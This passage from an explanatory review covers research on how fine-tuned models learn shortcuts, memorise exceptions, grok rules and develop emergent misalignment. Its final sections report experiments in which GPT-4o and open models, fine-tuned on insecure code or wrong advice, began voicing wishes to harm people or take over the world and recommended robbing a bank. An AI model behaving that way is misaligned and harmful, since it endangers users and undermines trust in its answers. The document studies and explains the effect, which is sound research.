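BERT-large is tiny by current standards, with 340 million weights, and all these models were classifiers that chose among a few labels. Some of the findings should still apply to large models that generate text. Supervised fine-tuning of a generative model uses the same kind of loss for each word, so the gradient on its output scores again equals the gap between prediction and target, and common cases will dominate early training. There is also no obvious reason for extractability to stop mattering.

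The exact shares may not apply to generative models. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers attach a new output layer with random weights, so the labels have no meaning until training begins. The model has to learn from the data whether label 1 stands for an "-ing" verb or the word "the". A generative model can be given an instruction that specifies which one is meant, and might then need no counterexamples. It could need far more if the training data contradicts the meaning it already associates with the labels. Tu and colleagues also trained for up to 20 epochs, while developers often fine-tune large models for one to three, which leaves less time to learn rare cases. The results also do not transfer directly to prompts. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to in-context learning is not straightforward.

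Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested text generation with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. They rewarded the model for continuing a film review positively if a certain feature was present and negatively otherwise. In one task, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. The model learned the easiest true feature without counterexamples. The share of counterexamples needed was 1 percent in a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5 percent in the rating task, and 50 percent in a task that required counting spaces.

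These counterexamples all had the shortcut without the true feature. The tests also included examples with the true feature but not the shortcut, where more counterexamples clearly helped only in the rating task. In the other tasks, GPT-2 may have learned "the shortcut on its own means negative" as an exception instead of learning the true rule.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a good and a bad answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. The researchers put a shortcut into either 10 or 90 percent of the training data and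 tested the models on data without that restriction. The table gives average accuracy at 10 percent, then at 90 percent, for five of the nine datasets.

| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic, result is always from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
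| Questions on a text, contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a text, come from its last 70% | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a text, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

In many cases, a ninefold increase in the share of data carrying the shortcut did little harm. But if 90 percent of the data carries the shortcut, the other 10 percent aren't necessarily counterexamples. A good answer without a date is only weak evidence against the rule "answers with dates are good". A bad answer with a date would contradict the rule directly, but the design left such answers out of the affected data.

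The last row is closest to the thousand reviews. If the remaining tenth of the questions had proper answers, they were counterexamples to the rule "always decline". A model that couldn't tell these questions from the rest would give "no answer" a probability of about 0.9 and decline nearly every time. The supervised models' fall to 10.8 percent fits that.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in arithmetic and that supervised fine-tuning is better for questions about a text. But the supervised models were also trained more. They went through the data three times with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00002, while the DPO models went through it once at 0.000003 and the KTO models once at 0.000005. The preference-trained models may therefore have stayed closer to the original Llama, which would also make them less sensitive to the shortcut.

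The evidence on larger models doesn't yet provide a figure comparable to Warstadt and colleagues' 0.1 to 1 percent. Testing a shortcut at only two levels is too little to find the point where a model switches rules, even if the remaining data had contradicted the shortcut.

### Overcorrection

Adding more counterexamples can teach a model a new bad rule. In the GPT-2 experiment on counting spaces, half the training data had to contradict the shortcut before the model handled such cases well. By then its rewards had dropped sharply on ordinary prompts that contained both the shortcut and the true feature. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which was right most of the time because so few training cases showed the true feature.

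Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found a large downside in models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 cases in which something in a picture suggests the wrong answer, such as an umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather, and generated ten similar pictures for each. They fine-tuned two models on some types of misleading picture, then tested them on real pictures of other misleading types and on ordinary pictures. Random guessing scores about 41 percent.

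| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary only | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Both kinds | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Generated misleading only | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |

Training on misleading pictures nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on new types of misleading picture but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by almost 17 points. Adding ordinary pictures to the training data recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on misleading ones. Across several mixes of the two, a larger share of misleading pictures raised accuracy on misleading pictures and lowered it on ordinary ones.

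Yang and colleagues interpret the gain as a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and the loss as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for much of their normal performance. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every misleading picture. That would help them on new misleading pictures and hurt them on ordinary ones, which is the pattern in the table. The misleading test set can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it held only about 25 real pictures per run.

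A warning in the prompt did less damage than fine-tuning, but the gain was also much smaller. When the team told the models to describe possible misleading features and not to rely on them, Llama's accuracy on misleading pictures rose from 35.5 to 50.0 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

Overcorrection doesn't have to be this severe. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then again on only 63,390 hard examples, which a much simpler model had either never learned or had learned and then got wrong again. Word overlap no longer predicted "follows" in this subset, so the ordinary cases had lost most of their advantage over the counterexamples. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9 to 70.5 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.1. For the question pairs,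 PAWS accuracy rose from 34.5 to 48.8 percent, while QQP accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The first round on the full data seems to have been essential, since models trained on the hard examples alone performed poorly.

Two papers from 2026 try to remove shortcuts without adding counterexamples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to break a false link while leaving the underlying features intact. In the shop example, the model would stop treating kettles as a sign of a bad review but would keep its representation of what a kettle is.

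*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct for a shortcut without changing the trained model. A second model rewrites each input so that the shortcut feature changes, for instance by turning a kettle review into a toaster review, and the original model's predictions on all the versions are combined in a weighted average. The best variant performed almost as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. However, the right weights depend on the training data, and estimating them from the model's own probabilities requires assumptions that may not hold. The method also works only if the shortcut is already known.

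## Keeping a rule while memorising its exceptions

Random labelling errors follow no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising each one. Networks often do this and still apply the general rule correctly to new cases.

Researchers study this by corrupting labels, or replacing some right answers in the training data with random wrong ones. No rule predicts the wrong answers, so a network that reproduces them reliably must have memorised them.

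### Addition with some wrong answers

Many of these experiments use modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p. With p = 97, for example, the answer to 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 divided by 97 leaves 13. There are only 9,409 possible pairs of numbers for this p, and researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

The table shows five invented entries, two with corrupted labels and one that the network never sees in training.

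| Pair | True answer | Training label | Pure rule | Pure lookup table | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 + 50 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 + 30 | 50 | 71 (corrupted) | 50 | 71 | 71 |
| 90 + 10 | 3 | 44 (corrupted) | 3 | 44 | 44 |
| 40 + 80 | 23 | none | 23 | a guess | 23 |

The corrupted pairs distinguish the mixture from the pure rule, and the unseen pair distinguishes it from the lookup table. In the kettle shop example, the mixture is a rule that gains exceptions one review at a time.

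Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small two-layer networks on this task and varied the share of corrupted labels from none to 90 percent. In their main example, the network trained on half of all pairs, with 35 percent of the labels corrupted (about 1,650 out of 4,700). Without any measures against memorisation, it scored close to 100 percent on both the training labels, including the wrong ones, and unseen pairs, so it had learned the rule and memorised the exceptions. With much more corruption or much less training data, the networks only memorised, fitting every training label but doing no better than chance on new pairs.

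### Removing the memorised errors

The rule and the errors take different forms in these networks, which helps in telling them apart. A network that has learned modular addition has weights that rise and fall in regular waves as the input number goes from 0 to 96. Waves suit the task because they repeat, as remainders do. In the idealised solution, a neuron with frequency f adds this term to the score of each possible answer q for the pair m + n:

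cos(2πf(m + n − q)/97)

The correct answer gets the highest score because its term is 1 at every frequency. Any other answer has positive terms at some frequencies and negative terms at others, and these nearly cancel.

Doshi and colleagues measured how wave-like each neuron was with the inverse participation ratio. To calculate it, they split a neuron's weights into frequencies and added up the squares of each frequency's share of the total strength. A neuron with a single frequency would have a ratio of 1, and one with ten equally strong frequencies would have a ratio of 0.1. In the network that had learned both the rule and the errors, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

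The team then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first made the network lose the rule but keep the memorised errors. The second test matters because the first result alone could mean only that memorised errors are fragile.

Developers can also discourage memorisation during training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With moderate weight decay, the network memorised only some of the errors. With more, it memorised none and gave the true sum even for the corrupted pairs, so it scored about 65 percent on the training labels and 100 percent on unseen pairs. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. The rule needs about 49 frequencies and the network had 500 neurons,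 so several neurons could share a frequency and the rule could survive losing a few. Weight decay and dropout both turned memorising neurons into wave-like ones. BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output.

Very strong weight decay eventually destroyed the rule as well as the memorised errors. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, and in three-layer networks, only weight decay made the network ignore all the errors. Dropout mostly stopped these networks from learning either the rule or the errors, and BatchNorm left the errors memorised. These methods also can't distinguish a labelling mistake from a genuine exception, so they could make a network ignore labels that are unusual but correct.

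### Rule and errors in the same neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that the rule and the errors were much harder to separate. They also trained two-layer networks on modular addition with p = 113, but corrupted up to about 80 percent of the labels. At that level, the networks answered unseen pairs poorly.

The network still contained the rule, however. Liu and Lu broke each neuron's weights into frequencies and kept only the strongest one. The filtered network was almost perfect on unseen pairs, even when 80 percent of the training labels were wrong. A network built from the deleted frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels and performed poorly on unseen pairs. So a single neuron could encode part of the rule in its main frequency and part of the memorised errors in the others.

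Removing whole neurons helped much less than filtering, and it helped most when there were few wrong labels. Filtering the remaining neurons worked less well than filtering the complete network, which suggests that the removed neurons had also held part of the rule.

The filter seems unlikely to have created the rule, even though it depends on knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves. The waves within each neuron also have to line up in a particular way for the sums to be correct, and Liu and Lu found that they roughly did. But filtering also improved networks trained on clean data, so it probably refines an imperfect rule as well as removing errors.

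The two projects differ in several ways:

| | Doshi and colleagues, main pruning test | Liu and Lu, standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's response to its input | Squares it | Sets negative values to zero (ReLU) |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Neurons | 500 | 17 to 4,097 |
| Training | 2,000 steps | 200,000 steps |

Any of these could be responsible for the different pruning results, but neither team changed them one at a time to find out which was. Width alone is a poor explanation, because Doshi and colleagues could also remove many neurons from networks of up to 10,000 neurons without losing the rule.

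The two teams also used pruning for different purposes. Doshi and colleagues started with a network that was already nearly perfect on unseen pairs, so they had to remove the errors without damaging the rule. Liu and Lu wanted to repair networks that the errors had already made less accurate. In their wide networks, they still found one set of neurons that was best for the rule and a separate set that was enough to reproduce the errors. The findings are therefore more similar than they first appear. Some neurons matter more for the rule and others for the errors, but separating them by pruning doesn't recover everything the network has learned.

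### What happens inside a transformer

Transformers also keep computing the right answer in cases where they have memorised a wrong one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, about 2,000 of them with wrong answers. For example, the training label for 3012 + 2473 might be 7143 instead of 5485.

By step 4,000, the model gave the right answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to switch to the wrong labels only after step 5,000. By the end, it had memorised almost all of them and was still nearly perfect on new sums.

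To see how the finished model produced a memorised error, the team read off the first digit of the answer it would have given at each layer. At the second layer, this digit was right for about half the corrupted sums and matched the wrong label for only about a tenth. By the next layer, it matched the wrong label for almost all of them. The second layer may have held only a partial sum, though, because adding the leading digits without carrying would also give the right first digit about half the time.

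A memorised error is easy to disrupt. When researchers supplied the correct first digit of the answer, the model completed the rest almost perfectly, even for sums it had memorised wrongly.

A model can store an error through a very specific change. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, the neuron's activation for that sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped suppress the true answer, 7564. The neuron kept its broader pattern of responses, though the pattern became noisier. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic.

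In a second task, the model had to combine two facts to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" It didn't need to identify the mentor to repeat a wrong answer it had memorised. Yet when the team erased the mentor's identity from its activations, the model got worse at producing the memorised answers too, though less so than the correct ones. The model used some of the rule's steps to produce its exceptions, so deleting a memorised exception could also damage the rule.

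The order of learning varies between tasks. Du and colleagues' addition model learned the rule first, but networks trained on modular addition often memorise first and acquire the rule much later (grokking). Liu and Lu claim that wrong labels can be learned faster than right ones at the very start of training. Their modular-addition results may be evidence of this early memorisation, but their second experiment, on images of handwritten digits, is not. After one pass through the data, that network matched 10.87 percent of the wrong labels and 2.86 percent of the right ones. A network that gets 97 percent of digits wrong will match about 11 percent of the wrong labels by chance if those labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits.

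### Wrong labels in pretrained models

Du and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, including a larger one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose weights they reset first. Their results therefore don't show what a pretrained language model does with exceptions to a rule it already knows.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) is closer to the shop's situation. It reports on three pretrained models fine-tuned on reviews with some positive and negative labels swapped at random. The table gives their accuracy.

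| Swapped labels | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

The models lost less than four points when a fifth of the labels were wrong, so they clearly kept the rule despite that many scattered counterexamples. Llama-2 did better with 30 percent wrong than with clean labels, so differences of a few points may well be chance.

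The larger losses at 40 percent are harder to explain, since a model that learned only the general tendency would keep the rule until half the labels were wrong. The models may have fitted some of the wrong labels in ways that affected their predictions on new reviews. Accuracy on new reviews isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show which wrong labels a model would reproduce.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* summarises work by Tänzer and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned BERT to recognise names in text with partly wrong labels. They identified three phases, in which the model fitted the data, settled, and then memorised the wrong labels. This resembles the order in Du and colleagues' addition model, and it suggests that stopping training early would keep the rule and leave out many of the exceptions.

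The effect of errors in training data depends on their type as well as their number. According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that language models are robust to many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but very sensitive to logical errors that invalidate every later step of a solution.

### The Tolerance Principle

Linguists have a formula for how many exceptions a rule can bear. English-speaking children learn to add "-ed" for the past tense, although "went" and "saw" don't follow the rule. In 2016, the linguist Charles Yang proposed that a learner will extend a rule to new words only if

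e ≤ N/ln N

where N is the number of different words the rule should cover, e is the number of exceptions among them, and ln is the natural logarithm. He called this the Tolerance Principle. Above the limit, the learner memorises every word separately.

Yang's argument is about the time it takes to find a word's form. Alves (2022), in *Deriving Dynamical Systems for Language Based on the Tolerance Principle*, sets it out step by step. Suppose a child knows 100 verbs. She could keep all 100 past tenses in one list, with the most frequent first, and search from the top. Or she could list only the exceptions and use the rule for every other verb. The second method is slow for regular verbs, because she has to check every exception before saying "walked".

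The calculation assumes Zipf's law, under which the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Write H(N) for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The average number of entries checked is then

full list: N/H(N)

exceptions, then rule: (e/N) × e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) × e

The first part of the second formula covers the exceptions, which the child finds partway down the short list. The second part covers the regular words, each of which takes e checks. The formula assumes that exceptions come up in speech in proportion to their share of the vocabulary.

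For 100 verbs, searching the full list takes 19.3 checks on average. Keeping the rule takes 9.3 checks with 10 exceptions and 27.7 with 40, so in the second case the child would do better to memorise everything. Yang gets the simple form N/ln N by replacing H(N) with ln N, which is a good approximation when N is large. The last column of the table gives the limit without this approximation.

| Words covered by the rule | Exceptions allowed by N/ln N | Share of words | Exceptions allowed by the full formula |
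|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| 100 | 21 | 21% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14% | 152 |

A rule can therefore have a larger share of exceptions when the vocabulary is small. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, counted 120 irregular verbs among 1,494 past-tense verbs in speech to children. The limit for that many verbs is 204 exceptions, so "-ed" easily qualifies as a general rule. When a rule has too many exceptions, their program divides the words into smaller groups and looks for a rule in each. German plurals have to be divided this way because none of the five main endings covers enough nouns to be the general rule. Dividing the words has the same effect as making one exception for all kettles.

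The principle makes two unusual predictions. The change at the limit should be sharp, and only the number of different words should matter, not how often the learner hears each one. Shi and Emond (2023) found a sharp change in 14-month-old infants, who learned a word-order rule when 5 of the 16 sentences they heard were exceptions but not when 6 were, and the predicted limit for 16 is 5.77. Adults seem to behave differently, since in some experiments with artificial languages they reproduced roughly the proportions they had heard.

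### A test on small language models

*Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) tests both predictions on BabyBERTa, a small model that learns by filling in hidden words and is designed to learn from about as much text as a young child hears. The researchers trained many copies from scratch, varying the number of training sentences, the share of exceptions, and whether the model saw the data four or ten times.

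In the first experiment, each sentence contained three invented words followed by the same words in a new order. The rule turned ABC into BAC, and exceptions turned it into ACB. The model then received 1,000 pairs of sentences made from new words. In each pair, one sentence followed the rule and the other used CAB, an order the model had never seen. The team counted an answer as correct if the model assigned a higher probability to the rule-following sentence.

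BabyBERTa needed far more data than an infant does. With four passes through the data, it learned nothing from 4,000 sentences or fewer, even when there were no exceptions. With ten passes, it began to learn at 2,000 sentences. Ten passes through 4,000 sentences gave about the same score as four passes through 10,000, so repetition mattered a great deal, contrary to the principle.

The threshold didn't hold either. For 4,000 sentences it is 482 exceptions, or 12 percent, but the models often scored well with more exceptions than that. To look for a sudden drop, the team fitted one straight line to the scores below the threshold and another to those above it, then tested for a significant gap between the lines at the threshold. They found none in any of the six conditions.

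High scores above the limit are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test compares BAC with an order the model had never seen. A model that had learned "usually BAC, sometimes ACB" would still prefer BAC, so it could pass without treating BAC as the general rule.

The second experiment avoids this problem. The training data were strings of 16 binary digits, and the rule was that the first digit is 1. Exceptions began with 0, and the other digits were random. At test, the model compared two strings that differed only in the first digit, so the rule competed directly with the exceptions. Each score was an average over three models. The models began to learn at 400 strings with four training passes and at 200 with ten. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of exceptions increased, again with no significant drop at the limit.

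Six tests without a significant gap don't prove there is no gap, especially with few models per condition. Still, the gradual decline, the high scores above the limit and the effect of repetition all count against the principle for this model. The experiments didn't test whether the models had memorised the exceptions, so they don't show whether BabyBERTa stored them separately or just gave the rule less weight.

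### Why the limit need not apply to networks

Yang's limit comes from saving the time it takes to search a list of exceptions before applying a rule. A standard network has no such time to save, because it runs the input through the same layers whether it has memorised ten exceptions or ten thousand.

The learner in Yang's account also has to choose between a rule and a complete list, while a network can have both. In Doshi and colleagues' main example, Yang's limit for 4,704 training pairs would be 556 exceptions. The network memorised about three times as many and still answered new pairs almost perfectly. This shows that the limit isn't a general law of learning, though it isn't a fair test of a theory about words, since every pair of numbers appeared equally often.

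Repetition also affects training methods that adjust the weights in small steps, since they adjust them again each time a sentence appears. Yang's formula does not account for repetition because it counts each word once.

Small adjustments don't rule out a sharp threshold, but there is reason to expect it at a different share of exceptions. As with the thousand favourable reviews, a fully trained model that couldn't tell in advance which binary strings were exceptions would switch its preference when exceptions reached 50 percent, whatever the size of the dataset. The gradual decline that Friedman and colleagues found at lower shares may therefore reflect unfinished training or partial memorisation.

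A network can memorise only so many exceptions before it loses the rule, and that limit depends partly on how developers train it. Doshi and colleagues' networks tolerated more corrupted labels when they trained on a larger share of the possible pairs, and weight decay raised the limit further.

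## When behaviour changes suddenly during training

Researchers have reported networks that train on the same data for a long time with little visible effect and then change their answers quickly, even though training adjusts their weights in small steps. The two best-known cases are grokking, which mostly occurs in small networks learning arithmetic, and emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in general. How abrupt these changes look depends partly on what the researchers measure.

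### How grokking works

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. With half the table as training data, the network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it still showed very little sign that it could fill in the other half, and it took almost a million steps to get nearly all of that half right.

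The network changed how it produced its answers without encountering any counterexamples during that time. The training entries stayed the same throughout, and the network had long been answering them correctly.

At first the network memorises the training entries, because that lowers the loss fastest. Meanwhile a general solution, which also works for the missing entries, grows slowly in the same weights. Weight decay then favours whichever solution needs less weight. Memorising needs some weight for every entry, while a rule needs about the same amount however many entries it covers. Suppose memorising takes 1 unit of weight per entry and the rule takes 1,000 units in total. With 4,000 training entries the rule needs less weight, so weight decay gradually removes the stored answers. With 500 entries memorising needs less, so weight decay doesn't push the network towards the rule.

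*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits this account to Varma and colleagues (2023), who used it to predict "ungrokking" and then confirmed the prediction. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data, even if none of that data contradicts the rule.

Having less training data also lengthens the delay. Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the entries in a table of permutations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen entries rose more or less together.

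It is less clear that weight decay is essential. Training with it took less than half as much data as most of the team's other methods, but the million-step run didn't use it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation (a restriction that discourages overfitting). They also cite a suggestion that instabilities in the training method can have a similar effect.

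### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the sums modulo 113. They worked out how the finished network adds, which is with waves like those in the previous section, at five main frequencies. They could then go back to saved copies from earlier in training and measure two things:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the answer. It shows how well the rule would do alone.
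- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. It shows how well the memorised answers would do alone.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted and excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | Falls on training sums, stays high on unseen ones | Restricted stays high, excluded falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: the rule forms | Flat on both | Restricted starts to fall, excluded rises |
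| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Drops suddenly on unseen sums | Restricted keeps falling, excluded levels off |

The network's performance barely changed for 8,000 epochs while the rule was forming, presumably because the memorised part outweighed the rule on unseen sums. If the rule favours the right answer by 3 and leftover memorising weights favour some wrong answer by 5, the network gets the sum wrong. It gets the sum right once the rule's lead has grown to 6 and the wrong answer's lead has shrunk to 2. Accuracy rises steeply because this happens for many sums at about the same time.

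These measures have limited use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues had to know the finished solution before they could look for it in earlier copies of the model. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Grokking may be rare in ordinary fine-tuning. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on film reviews, handwritten digits and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed a slightly non-standard setup.

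### Narrow bad answers, broad bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment can appear when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on counterexamples to what it has learned. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. Each answer is a counterexample to the generalisation that an assistant helps its user. After fine-tuning, the model sometimes said in response to unrelated questions that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, so it had not just made an exception for code.

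The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting behaviour and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even the misaligned model therefore gave ordinary answers most of the time.

Two controls help to identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, so training on code isn't enough to cause it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* recounts that the same insecure code didn't produce it either when the team presented the code as educational material. The effect therefore depended on the apparent motive for writing the security holes as well as on the holes themselves.

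*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers generated 6,000 questions per subject, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but models trained on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly could rob a bank.

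### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only when three quarters of the code answers were. They trained a separate model on each mixture, so we can't tell from these end-of-training results when any one model changed.

A quarter is well below the half at which a model would change its preferred answer, according to the arithmetic for the thousand kettle reviews. The two results are compatible because misalignment tests sample from the model's possible answers. A model that gives a bad answer a probability of 0.25 will produce it a quarter of the time, even though it still prefers the good one.

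Model size may matter as much as the dose. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Both are very large, with 671 and 235 billion weights. All 12 models became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. The researchers note that this advice overlaps with their test questions about safety and harm, so part of that result may just be the models repeating what they had learned.

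### When in training it happens

In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run on insecure code, the model's alignment score stayed close to that of a copy trained on secure code until step 8 of 40, then fell sharply. By then the model had learned 93 percent of the task. The average share learned before misalignment appeared was also 93 percent across the seven runs that produced it, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. That didn't work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared about 39 percent of the way through on average and they could never avoid it while keeping 90 percent of the task performance.

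Betley and colleagues compared their result to grokking, and the late onset in code fits that. But the comparison is loose, because Schreiber and Goldstein's models went through the data only once, in about 40 steps. There was no long period in which they had memorised the training set and weight decay could favour a simpler solution.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, Arnold and Lörch (2025) broke the overall change in behaviour into parts. Alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the change and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden shift in a model's overall behaviour could therefore be mostly a shift in style.

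Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in a much simpler setup. They froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on called an adapter. To detect a turning point, they compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of the current one if the adapter is moving in a straight line, and on the same side if it turns back.

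Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B and bad financial advice. They reproduced the misalignment and saw a sudden turn at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. Later phases of training showed only irregular waves. The mismatch is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measured the turn in a small adapter and the behaviour in a larger one. Still, it would be unwise to treat Turner's transition as an established feature of emergent misalignment.

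### Reversing it with good data

The reversal took far fewer examples than the original change. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps (about 120 examples, by their count), misalignment had fallen to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

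By the end, however, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice, although the health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps.

Rao and colleagues conclude that a very fast reversal in their first experiments was largely an artefact of answer length. In those experiments, 40 good financial answers were enough to realign the model, and further bad data then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, further bad data could misalign the model again. The OpenAI result used a different model and different data, so this finding doesn't refute it, but anyone repeating it should match the lengths.

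### A revised rule or a different persona

These models may have learned a new generalisation during fine-tuning, such as "give harmful answers". Or they may have already learned in pretraining how malicious characters talk, and fine-tuning may have made them more likely to answer as one.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* argues for the second and treats the persona as a shortcut. Every answer in the insecure-code dataset fits both "write insecure code" and "write as someone who hides malicious intent", and there are no minority examples to separate the two. The paper describes a model's answers as a mixture over personas:

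P(answer | prompt) = sum over personas of P(persona | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, persona)

Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers 80 percent of the time and a careful one never does. If the model assigns the malicious persona a probability of 0.001, about one in 1,250 answers will be harmful. If fine-tuning on code raises that probability to 0.25 for every prompt, the rate rises to 20 percent, on questions about money or history as well as code. The model's knowledge of money or history doesn't have to change. The educational version of the code also fits this account, because its author has a harmless motive.

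The paper tests the idea by fine-tuning a model once, finding the direction in which its weights changed most, and then fine-tuning again from the start with updates in that direction blocked. In a coding model with 32 billion weights, blocking those updates removed all the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the performance on the coding task. So the model didn't need the broad change to learn the narrow task.

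There is also direct evidence of such personas inside the models. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into many features, to find features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most important one responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining-style text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open-weight models and traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

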